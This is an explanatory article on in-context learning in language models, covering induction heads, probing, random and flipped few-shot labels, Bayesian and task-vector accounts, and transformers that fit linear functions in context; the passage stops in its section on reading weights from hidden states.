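# In-context learning and chain-of-thought as evidence of world representations in language models

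## The question, the terms and the two rival explanations

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. Developers train it on a very large body of text, and it then writes by adding one piece at a time. Language models do several things that most people would not expect from this description. They pick up tasks from a few examples, and they solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. The numbers inside them also sometimes correspond to facts about what the text describes, such as the position on a game board. Researchers disagree about whether these findings show real abstraction or have simpler explanations.

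Here is a prompt that contains a task but no instruction:

```
sea → mer
bread → pain
night → nuit
house →
```

A capable model continues with "maison". Each complete line is a *demonstration*, a worked example in the prompt, and a prompt with several demonstrations is a *few-shot prompt*. *In-context learning* is doing a new task from material in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

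Now an arithmetic question, with an answer of the kind a model might write:

> A library has 4 shelves with 12 books on each. Readers borrow 9 books and later bring back 3 of them. How many books are on the shelves now?
>
> Four shelves of 12 make 48 books. Taking away 9 leaves 39. Adding back 3 gives 42. The answer is 42.

The sentences before the final answer are a *chain of thought*. They become part of the text the model uses to predict what follows, so the 48 is already in that text when the model produces the 39. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well), to write long chains of thought.

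### How a transformer predicts the next token

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Its layers then revise these lists one after another. The list for one token at one layer is called a *hidden state*. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program uses these probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

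Two kinds of component do the revising. Small feed-forward networks, or MLPs, transform each token's hidden state separately. *Attention heads* copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head computes a "query" q from the current token's hidden state, and a "key" k and a "value" v from the hidden state of every token up to that point. The weight it puts on token j is

a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d),

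where d is the length of the query. The head then adds a transformed version of Σ_j a_j v_j to the current hidden state. In words: it copies mostly from tokens whose keys match the query, and training settles what counts as a match.

Training adjusts the model only to raise the probability it gives to the token that came next. The "loss" is the negative logarithm of that probability. The objective has no term for tasks, rules or the state of the world, so if a model represents any of these, it does so because the representation helped with prediction.

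### The induction circuit

Researchers understand one mechanism of in-context learning rather well, at least in small models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the *induction circuit*, a pair of attention heads in different layers that together apply the rule "if B followed A before, predict B after A". For example, if "Mrs Dursley" has occurred once in a text and the text reaches a second "Mrs", the circuit predicts "Dursley". Here A is "Mrs" and B is "Dursley", assuming for simplicity that each word is one token.

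1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token into the hidden state of the token after it. The hidden state at "Dursley" now also records that "Mrs" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the second head, the induction head proper, forms a query from the second "Mrs". The query matches keys that record a preceding "Mrs", and the key at "Dursley" is one.
3. The induction head copies the identity of "Dursley" into the hidden state at the second "Mrs", which makes "Dursley" more likely as the next token.

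An ordinary one-layer model cannot do this, because a head that compares two tokens directly has no access to what came before either one. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, and one-layer models then gained the ability too.

The rule holds whatever A and B are, and it works even on repeated sequences of random tokens that the model cannot have memorised. It fails, as one would expect, when A is next followed by something other than B. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the first "Mrs Potter" comes after two cases of "Mrs Dursley", and the model whose predictions the team traced got worse at predicting "Potter" there once induction heads had formed.

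Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, which shows how much prediction improves with more context. Early in training, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (natural-logarithm units), in the same narrow window in which induction heads appeared. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. When the team removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared.

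That is good causal evidence, but only for small models and this particular measure. The team ran no removals on its full-scale models, where the evidence is mostly that the two things appear together. The result also does not automatically carry over to few-shot prompts, because getting better at prediction late in a text is broader and vaguer than doing a new task from three demonstrations.

There are hints that it might partly carry over. In a model with 13 billion parameters (weights), the team found induction heads that do more than copy. One helped translate between English, French and German by attending to the matching place in the other language. Another worked on lines of made-up text that followed one of four templates, each line ending in a number that identified its template. At "January bird", this head attended mainly to "April fish", which has the same month-and-animal pattern,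 rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. On similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention in the right places. These are hand-picked examples from one model, and the paper presents them only as evidence that the idea is plausible.

The circuit makes it hard to draw a clean line between copying and abstraction. It copies, but its rule for copying also applies to tokens that never appeared together in training, and that generality is much of what people usually mean by an abstract rule.

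### Probes and interventions

Suppose a character in a short story moves a key from a drawer to a pocket to a table. To investigate whether a language model keeps track of the key, a researcher can run thousands of such stories through the model, save the hidden state h at the last token of each, label each with the key's true location, and train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the location from h. The probe is often linear, which means it computes a score w_c·h + b_c for each location c and predicts the location with the highest score. If the probe does well on stories it wasn't trained on, the hidden states contain information that can be used to recover the key's location.

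The model may not use this information, since later layers can ignore much of what a hidden state contains. For example, a probe can recover the number of letters in "giraffe" from a hidden state that encodes the word, whether or not word length affects the next prediction. And if the hidden state holds only a record of the sentences, a flexible enough probe may learn to track the key through them, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe's abilities more than the model's.

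To test for use, researchers make an *intervention*, which means they edit hidden states and check whether the output changes as predicted. In the key example, they would alter h until the probe's output changes from "drawer" to "pocket", then run the remaining layers without changing the text. If the model now completes "she took the key from her" with "pocket", later layers used the information the probe found. A null result is harder to interpret, since the model may hold a second copy of that information elsewhere. Removing a whole attention head, as Olsson and colleagues did, is a less precise intervention that shows the head matters but not, by itself, what information it carried.

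A *world representation* is a pattern in a language model's hidden states from which the state of the world can be read and which the model uses in its predictions. A *world model* is a set of such representations, with the rules for updating them, that supports prediction. "World" can mean something as small as a board game. Some researchers define world models more strictly and require, for instance, that they capture causes.

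### The inference at issue

The argument from these findings to abstraction usually runs like this:

1. The model succeeds on new inputs.
2. An internal structure that mirrors the relevant part of the world explains the success.
3. So the model has abstracted. It has a rule or concept that applies to new instances whatever their surface details.

*Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who argued in 2023 that language models understand the world to some extent. His evidence was an experiment on the board game Othello, which he considered "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models", though he conceded that there is no agreed scientific test for understanding.

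This is an inference to the best explanation, and it can fail in several ways. Inputs that look new may have appeared in the training data, which is enormous and which outsiders often cannot search. Researchers may be able to decode an internal structure with a probe even though the model doesn't use it, or the structure may explain only part of the model's success. Even a structure that the model does use may match the world on the inputs researchers tried but not on inputs that are *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the training data. The strength of the argument also depends on how poorly the competing explanations account for the success.

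### Retrieval and shortcuts

The main rival explanation is that the model relies on retrieval and shortcuts. *Retrieval* means that the model has stored a vast amount of text and answers by adapting whatever is closest to the prompt. A *shortcut* is a rule that works on familiar data because of a coincidental regularity and fails elsewhere.

Shortcuts were a known problem well before large language models. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a neural network that researchers trained to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did well on photographs like those in its training set, but the researchers noticed that it was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the photograph had a ruler in it. In their data, lesions photographed with rulers were more often malignant, so a ruler helped predict the label even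 though it has nothing to do with what makes a lesion dangerous.

New photographs from the same collection would not have exposed the problem, because they would have contained the rulers too. The data fitted both a rule about rulers and a rule about lesions. Which one a network learns depends partly on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another. Changing something that should make no difference does expose a shortcut. Mitchell gives the example of a system that had learned to play the video game Breakout and seemed highly skilled, but whose performance collapsed when researchers shifted the paddle by a few pixels. The usual equivalent for language models is a *counterfactual task*, which changes a convention in a familiar task, such as the order of the alphabet, so that recall does not help.

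A sceptic can easily explain away both prompts at the start of this section. English and French word lists are common online, so the three demonstrations may only indicate which stored ability to use. Olsson and colleagues likewise note that in-context learning may mean learning an ability or merely "locating" one. The library problem resembles many textbook exercises, and a model could fill in the numbers by following the pattern of their worked solutions. This doesn't show that a model does work that way, only that a right answer to an ordinary question is weak evidence either way.

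The two explanations are compatible, since a model could recall the French for "house" and still use a world representation to track the key. They differ in what they predict for unfamiliar cases and for the effects of an intervention.

### Who holds which view

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made the case for world models in March 2023, the day after the company released GPT-4. In a talk reported in NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), he said that a network that learns to predict text learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". He argued that text is a projection of the world, so a network that compresses text well enough has to recover something of the world behind it. The transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) includes his example of a detective novel, in which the network has to predict the next word on the last page, just as the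 detective is about to name the culprit.

Reliably predicting the culprit's name across many unfamiliar detective novels would surely take some grasp of plot and motive. But a model that is right only some of the time might be relying on a convention of the genre, that the least likely guest did it, so the example establishes less than it seems to. Sutskever replies that the representation gets more precise as prediction gets more accurate, which is an empirical claim about what models learn in training.

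Mitchell cites Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, for the opposing view that language models owe their success largely to "approximate retrieval" from memorised training data. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning had made a stronger claim in their August 2022 essay, *AI and the limits of language*. They argued that a system that learns from language alone would never come near human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". Their reason, as The Decoder summarises it, was that language holds only a small part of human knowledge and that much of the rest is neither verbal nor symbolic.

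In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked 327 active authors in natural language processing (NLP) whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. For models that also learn from images or other data, the share was 67%. The question was about what is possible in principle, and the survey deliberately left "understand" undefined, so some of the disagreement may be about the word's meaning. Only 36% thought that text-based tests could measure understanding. Some respondents seem to have believed that a model could learn to understand from text but that its written answers could not prove it, which is one reason to look at hidden states.

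In a later survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked about intelligence instead. They collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025, mostly from academics, across several fields. Of the respondents, 29% agreed that the language models of the day were intelligent, and 54% said that the models lacked generalization, the ability to handle new types of data and situations. The two surveys cannot show a trend because their questions and populations differ. The later responses also concern models that are now about two years old.

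The two best-known figures in this debate have since added to their positions. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Sutskever compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every known technique, but who will probably have a worse career than a student who did well after 100 hours. Sutskever still described the training text as the world projected by people onto text. But the comparison separates learning a great deal about the world from being able to apply that knowledge in new situations, and the argument for abstraction needs both.

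LeCun, who has since founded AMI Labs and chairs it, spoke in Seoul on 12 October 2026. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he granted that language models can prove theorems and pass professional exams, but said that they lack a reliable grasp of physical cause and effect and that robots still struggle with chores a ten-year-old manages without training. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) quotes him as saying that understanding language "turns out to be easy" and that understanding the real world does not. LeCun uses "world model" to mean a system that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. The failures of household robots are fair evidence about that kind of model, but much weaker evidence about whether a network trained on text keeps track of a game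 board, a street map or a key in a drawer.

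## Few-shot prompts that still work with wrong answers

Few-shot prompts became widely known through GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it with only an instruction ("zero-shot"), with an instruction and one demonstration ("one-shot"), and with as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that GPT-3 had to answer from memory, its accuracy rose from 64.3% zero-shot to 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. On CoQA, a set of questions about given passages, its scores in the same order were 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0 out of 100. Larger models often benefited more from demonstrations.

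It isn't obvious what the demonstrations contribute. Seeing one trivia question answered almost never helps with the next, so the seven-point gain on TriviaQA probably came from things like the expected form of an answer. Brown and colleagues explicitly left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from training.

### Random labels

One way to find out is to put wrong answers in the prompt. Here, a coin toss decided each label:

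```
A warm, funny film. → negative
I walked out after an hour. → negative
The best cast in years. → positive
A dull script, badly acted. →
```

The first label is wrong and the other two happen to be right. Someone who didn't know what "positive" and "negative" meant could not learn the task from a list like this, however long it was.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) compared prompts that had randomly labelled demonstrations with prompts that had correctly labelled ones. They tested six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, on 26 datasets covering sentiment, paraphrase, hate speech, question answering and similar tasks. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations. They scored answers in two ways, by the probability of each label given the text and by the probability of the text given each label, and counted each model twice, for a total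 of 12. Nearly all of the 12 scored between 0 and 5 points lower with random labels. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks.

Random labels are still right half the time when there are two options, so the team also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, these prompts kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice tasks. But its classification score fell by nearly 10 points, so the labels did matter for some tasks.

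Other changes hurt performance more. When Min and colleagues replaced the texts in the demonstrations with unrelated sentences, most set-ups lost 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text. The team concluded, roughly as a sceptic would predict, that demonstrations help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which labels are possible and how the prompt is laid out.

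The set of labels in a prompt can override a model's correct judgement. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models eight short animal descriptions, all labelled "cat", then a description of a dog to label. Accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when the prompt had both labels in equal numbers. In one model, Llama-3.2-1B, Liu converted each layer's hidden states into token probabilities. The middle layers gave "dog" the higher probability almost every time, but later layers reversed this.

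### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, named the two possibilities that Brown and colleagues had left open. In *task recognition*, the model identifies a familiar task from the demonstrations and applies what it learned in training. In *task learning*, it picks up a new mapping from inputs to labels.

To separate recognizing a task from learning it from the examples, the team tested models on 16 classification datasets with correct labels, random labels, and abstract labels such as 0 and 1, assigned anew for each prompt. Only recognition can help when the labels are random. When they are abstract, the model has to use how the texts and labels are paired, because nothing else in the prompt indicates whether 1 means a good review or a bad one.

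With random labels, even models with 350 million parameters beat chance, but accuracy changed little as models or prompts grew. Accuracy did rise with model and prompt size when the labels were abstract. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with abstract labels as with correct ordinary labels. So the finding of Min and colleagues is partly specific to smaller models.

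Pan and colleagues concede that what they call learning might be "an advanced form" of recognition. A model that labels good reviews "1" can still use its stored notion of a good review, and needs the prompt only to show which symbol goes with it.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*, suggest a possible source of the tolerance of random labels. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of items and labels, where each item's correct label depended on which of three tasks applied. Accuracy stalled at 30–40% while the network ignored the demonstrations. It stalled again at about 75%, when the network attended to the labels in the prompt but not to which item each belonged to. It reached 100% only after the network began to pair each item with its label. Shuffling the labels would hardly affect a network in the middle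 phase. Large models may contain something similar, but the experiment doesn't show that they do.

### Flipped labels

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested demonstrations that contradicted the meaning of the labels, with every good review labelled "negative" and every bad one "positive". They used 16 demonstrations per class and scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so a low score means that the model followed the prompt. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when the labels were flipped. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every answer, and about 50% if it had guessed at random.

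Small models' accuracy barely changed, and the researchers concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with scale. Size can't be the only factor, though, since GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about chance despite its 175 billion parameters. Instruction tuning also made a difference. Accuracy fell as low as 31% for Google's PaLM models, but never below chance for their instruction-tuned versions.

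Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disagree with both earlier teams. They measured the probability of each label as well as accuracy, which doesn't change if a model's confidence in the right label drops from 95% to 60%. On this measure, random labels almost always made predictions worse when the model could do the task in the first place. Kossen and colleagues add that Min and colleagues mostly used 16 demonstrations and tested only one model above 20 billion parameters, and that the harm grows with the number of demonstrations and the size of the model.

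They also found that small models respond to flipped labels, contrary to what Wei's team had claimed. But even large models remained less certain with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, and the gap levelled off as demonstrations were added. They concluded that demonstrations cannot fully overcome a preference from training. That may be too general, because the models of 2023 had room for relatively few demonstrations.

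The paper's most telling experiment used private messages between two of its authors, and the models had to identify who wrote each one. The messages could not have been in the training data, and the models had presumably not learned either writer's style. Every model except a small instruction-tuned one beat chance, and the Llama 2 models improved with more demonstrations. This is hard to explain as recognition of a stored task, though a model could still rely on familiar features of style, such as punctuation or slang.

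### The Bayesian account

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed a theory in which recognition does all the work. Documents have an underlying "concept", such as the format of a short biography, and a model that predicts text well has to infer the concept from what it has seen so far. It can do the same with a few-shot prompt:

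p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

In words, the prediction is an average over all the concepts, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each one.

Their example is a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Suppose there are only two candidate tasks, naming a nationality and naming an occupation. Both start at a probability of 0.5, and each demonstration is four times as likely under the nationality task. After one demonstration, the probability of that task is

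(0.5 × 4) / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.8.

After two examples, the probability of the nationality task is 16/17, or about 0.94. If "Polish" has a probability of 0.6 under the nationality task and 0.02 under the other task, its predicted probability rises from 0.31 with no examples to 0.48 after one and 0.57 after two.

If the first line is changed to "Albert Einstein was Indian", it is false but still looks much more like a statement of nationality than of occupation. If each such false line is three times as likely under the nationality task as under the occupation task, two of them raise the probability of the nationality task to 0.9. The theory can therefore explain why random labels do so little harm.

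Xie and colleagues tested this theory on artificial text generated from five concepts, each a different set of rules for which symbols tend to follow which. Transformers trained on this text predicted better when given more demonstrations or longer ones. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept, or when the prompts followed concepts absent from training. The proof also assumes that the prompt's concept is among those from training. So abstract labels and private messages fit the theory only if the stored concepts include very general ones, such as "these two symbols stand for two kinds of text". That is possible, but allowing such general concepts makes the theory harder to refute.

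There is also evidence that models don't weigh demonstrations as this theory would suggest. If all the demonstrations come from a single task, their order shouldn't matter. But when Kossen and colleagues switched from ordinary to flipped labels halfway through a prompt, or the reverse, predictions leaned towards the labelling that came last. A Bayesian learner that allowed for a change of task would do this too. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a related result, that language models violate the "martingale property", which requires that a learner's predictions not drift, on average, when it treats its own predictions as further data.

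Liu also objects that a Bayesian should treat varied nonsense labels as uninformative. When the demonstrations used labels such as "foo", "vex" and "orb", models put 42–67% of their probability on those labels and under 0.2% on "dog". This objection seems weaker, because a Bayesian could reasonably infer that the next label will be nonsense too.

The theory does better as a rough description of behaviour. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) used a model of belief updating to predict how strongly a language model would follow flipped sentiment labels. The predictions correlated with behaviour at 0.96 on held-out cases. The language model needed many more demonstrations to follow flipped labels than to adopt a persona, as one would expect if flipped labels start with a low prior probability.

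### Task vectors and function vectors

If a model works out which task a prompt demonstrates, its hidden states should contain some representation of that task. Two teams found one independently in 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, extracted it as follows:

1. They ran a model on a few demonstrations and a dummy query, for example "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →".
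2. They saved the hidden state at the last arrow, at a middle layer. This is the *task vector*.
3. They ran the model on a new query with no demonstrations, "Egypt →", and replaced the hidden state at the arrow, at the same layer, with the saved one.
4. The remaining layers then produced an answer, ideally "Cairo".

Because the team made the vector before the model had seen "Egypt", the vector cannot simply contain the answer. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this procedure kept about 80–90% of few-shot accuracy. Without demonstrations or a vector, the models got 10–20% of answers right. The vector could also override a prompt. When the demonstrations showed the last item of a list but Hendel and colleagues inserted the vector for the first item, the model gave the first item 78% of the time.

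Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the information to particular attention heads. They averaged each head's output at the final token over many prompts for one task. Then they took prompts with shuffled labels, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The *function vector* for task t is the sum of the average outputs ā of the heads with the largest effects across tasks (A):

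v_t = Σ_{a ∈ A} ā_t

Ten attention heads were enough to build v_t in GPT-J. With no demonstrations in the prompt, adding v_t about a third of the way through the layers raised GPT-J's accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that the models answered correctly with ten demonstrations. The vectors also worked in ordinary prose. With the antonym vector added, GPT-J completed 'The word "x", means' with the antonym of x 55% of the time, up from 1.5%.

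A function vector appears to contain more than a list of likely answers, although the one for capitals does decode to words like "Moscow" and "Paris". When Todd and colleagues built a new vector to match the top 100 words of the antonym vector, it got only 4.8% of antonyms right, compared with 48.2% for the original.

They could sometimes combine vectors too. Starting from the vector for "copy the last item", they added the vector for "capital of the first item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The resulting vector made GPT-J name the capital of the last country in a list 60% of the time, compared with 32% for ten demonstrations. The same method failed for translation into French, where the combined vector worked 6% of the time, compared with 45% for ten demonstrations.

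These interventions show that models represent some tasks separately from the words used to demonstrate them, which is a kind of abstraction. But antonyms and capitals are familiar from training, and Todd and colleagues describe the vector as triggering a procedure rather than performing it. The results are therefore stronger evidence that models recognize tasks they already know than that they learn new ones from the prompt.

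### How newer models bind new labels

Recent results with altered labels are mixed. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that prompting alone "struggles severely" when "yes" and "no" are swapped in a navigation puzzle. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that models could learn flipped labels from the prompt. These included state-space models, which use a running summary of the text instead of attention. In audio models, *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) found that shuffling the labels made speech recognition worse but had little effect on emotion recognition.

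*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models cannot flip their labels. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero, but this metric counts predictions that match both the true label and the inverted one, so it is always zero when there are only two labels. The more useful figure is that about 52% of predictions on two sentiment datasets matched the inverted labels, which is close to chance.

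In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) worked out how models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for a pleasant evening and "bar" for a bad meal. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty attention heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence to the label after it. About ninety heads in later layers then compare the class of the new sentence with these stored classes and copy the label that matches. This resembles the induction circuit, except that it matches classes instead of identical tokens.

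In one test, replacing a demonstration's sentence with one from the other class, while keeping the original label, shifted the answer by 2.87 nats, compared with only 0.08 nats when the new sentence came from the same class. So the answer depended on the sentence's class and hardly at all on its wording.

Gao and Gao also compared ordinary word labels with flipped ones in four sizes of Qwen3. This let them split the model's preference for an answer into a part that follows the demonstrations and a part that follows the meaning of the label. With flipped labels, the two parts pull in opposite directions:

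| Model size | Demonstrations (nats) | Word meaning (nats) | Net preference for the flipped label (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

At 8 billion parameters, the flipped label is typically almost three times as probable as the other. Both parts grow with size, but the influence of the demonstrations grows faster, so a gradual change inside the model can look like a new ability once that influence overtakes the other part. This trend gives some reason to expect that today's strongest models, which are far larger, follow flipped labels more readily, but it doesn't prove that they do.

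These models learn something modestly abstract from the prompt, since the link between a class and a label holds for new sentences and for labels with no prior meaning. The classes themselves, such as complaints or animals, mostly come from training. The private messages come closest to an exception. In a cleaner test, the experimenter would pick a rule at random from an unlimited family, such as a linear function that the model must infer from pairs of numbers.

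## Transformers that fit a linear function from examples

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, ran a test of this kind. For each prompt, they picked a random list of numbers w and used it to turn inputs x into outputs y = w·x, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With two numbers per input, a prompt might look like this:

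```
(1, 0) → 2
(0, 1) → 1
(1, 1) →
```

Here w is (2, 1), so the answer is 2 + 1 = 3. In the experiment, each input had 20 numbers, and prompts had up to 40 examples. The model was a transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, tiny compared with language models. The team trained it from scratch on only these prompts, so it had never processed any text. Every prompt had a new w, for a total of 32 million functions during training.

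The transformer can be compared with least squares, the standard statistical method, which chooses the w that minimizes the squared errors on the examples. Without noise, least squares needs 20 examples to find 20 unknown numbers exactly. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, whereas always answering 0 gives an error of about 1. With fewer than 20 examples, which are too few to determine w completely, the transformer did about as well as least squares.

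Retrieving the closest training function can't explain this. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among the 32 million training functions would give an error of about 0.2. They also trained a model on only 10,000 functions, where the best match would give an error of about 0.5, and it did about as well as the first model.

The team then tested the model on kinds of inputs it had not seen in training. In one test, each coordinate had the same sign in all the examples, so the new input almost always lay in a different region from them. With 40 examples, the error was 0.004, several times higher than before but still far lower than a method that copies the answers of nearby examples could achieve. When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, the model matched least squares up to 10 examples and then stopped improving.

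Changes of scale are more revealing. If every input triples, every output triples too, and least squares still finds w exactly. The transformer's error after 40 examples was:

| | × 1/3 | × 1/2 | unchanged | × 2 | × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w rescaled | 0.0012 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 | 0.0278 |
| inputs rescaled | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.0006 | 0.043 | 0.58 |

So the model learned a procedure that works for almost any w of ordinary size, but only for inputs about as large as those in training.

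The procedure also depends on the family of functions used in training. Garg and colleagues trained another transformer on small decision trees, which pick an output by checking whether certain inputs are positive. After 100 examples from a new tree, its error was 0.12. XGBoost, a widely used program for fitting trees, had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 when the team gave it only the signs of the inputs. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the transformer's training had given it an inductive bias towards exactly these trees, while XGBoost is designed for many kinds of data.

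### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

How could a network with fixed weights fit a new function? Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed that it does so by gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. Gradient descent starts with a guess at w and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For N examples, the error is

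L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·x_i − y_i)²

and one step with learning rate η changes w by

Δw = −(η/N) Σ (w·x_i − y_i) x_i.

If the first guess is w = 0, the term w·x_i disappears, and after one step

w = (η/N) Σ y_i x_i.

The prediction for a new input x is therefore

w·x = (η/N) Σ y_i (x_i·x).

An attention head can compute this sum. Ordinary attention calculates its weights with an exponential formula called the "softmax". *Linear attention* leaves out the softmax, so its output is Σ (k_i·q) v_i. If the key is x_i, the value is y_i and the query is the new input x, the output is Σ y_i (x_i·x). Multiplying this by η/N, which can be part of the layer's fixed weights, gives exactly the prediction above.

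The prompt at the start of this section shows the two calculations side by side. With two examples, N = 2, so setting η = 2 gives η/N = 1.

- By gradient descent, w = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1), and the prediction for (1, 1) is 2 + 1 = 3.
- By attention, the query (1, 1) has a product of 1 with each key. The head adds 1 × 2 and 1 × 1, which is also 3.

One step was enough here because the two inputs are at right angles and of equal length, and the learning rate was right. If the second example is instead (1, 1) → 3, which fits the same w, and the new input is (1, 2), the right answer is 4. With η = 1, the prediction is 5.5 after the first step, then 3.75, 4.25 and 4.06 after the next three. A transformer can take these steps in successive layers, because each layer can also subtract its predictions from the y_i, so that the next layer works on the remaining errors.

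This only proves that suitable weights exist. To find out whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on regression prompts. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step, including on inputs outside the training range, where both did badly. After a simple rescaling, the learned weights also matched the weights the team had derived by hand, which is much stronger evidence that the layer implements a gradient step than similar predictions alone. However, *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of this kind can do no better than one gradient step, so a well-trained layer would almost have to match it.

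Deeper models with linear attention did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer. GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps, described them well. The match was worse with softmax attention, which real language models mostly use, and a single softmax layer could not equal one gradient step.

The team also tried giving the model each x and y as separate tokens, as in most prompts. A two-layer model then matched one step of gradient descent, and its first layer seemed mainly to join each x to its y. The induction circuit begins in much the same way, with a head that copies information between neighbouring tokens.

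### Which algorithm standard transformers use

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared the predictions of ordinary softmax transformers with those of several textbook methods. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though the match was not good. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, a version of least squares that prefers small values of w, and models with eight or more were closest to least squares itself. When the team added noise to the outputs, a large model's predictions were closest to ridge regression with the strength of that preference set to the statistical optimum for the amount of noise.

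Two methods can give similar answers and still work differently. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) compared the precision of transformers and gradient descent. Gradient descent can keep improving until it reaches the limits of computer arithmetic. Standard transformers stalled at an error about a million times larger, and going from 32 to 64 layers made almost no difference. When the team made the target values ten times as large, a 12-layer transformer's error rose by a factor of 100 million, while gradient descent stayed about as precise. They traced part of the problem to multiplication, which one layer of softmax attention cannot do exactly.

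This is good evidence against the idea that standard transformers run textbook gradient descent. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they fit functions, since an error of 10⁻⁸ is small enough for most purposes. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports signs that different training runs of the same small architecture reached the least-squares answer in different ways.

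### Reading w from the hidden states

In these experiments, w is the hidden cause of the data. It never appears in the prompt, but it determines every output, and a model that infers it can predict the output for any new input. Akyürek and colleagues used probes to look for it in a transformer trained on inputs of four numbers. Their probes could recover two quantities:

- Σ y_i x_i, the sum that appears in the first gradient step, which became readable at around layer 7;
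- the least-squares estimate of w, which became readable at around layer 12.

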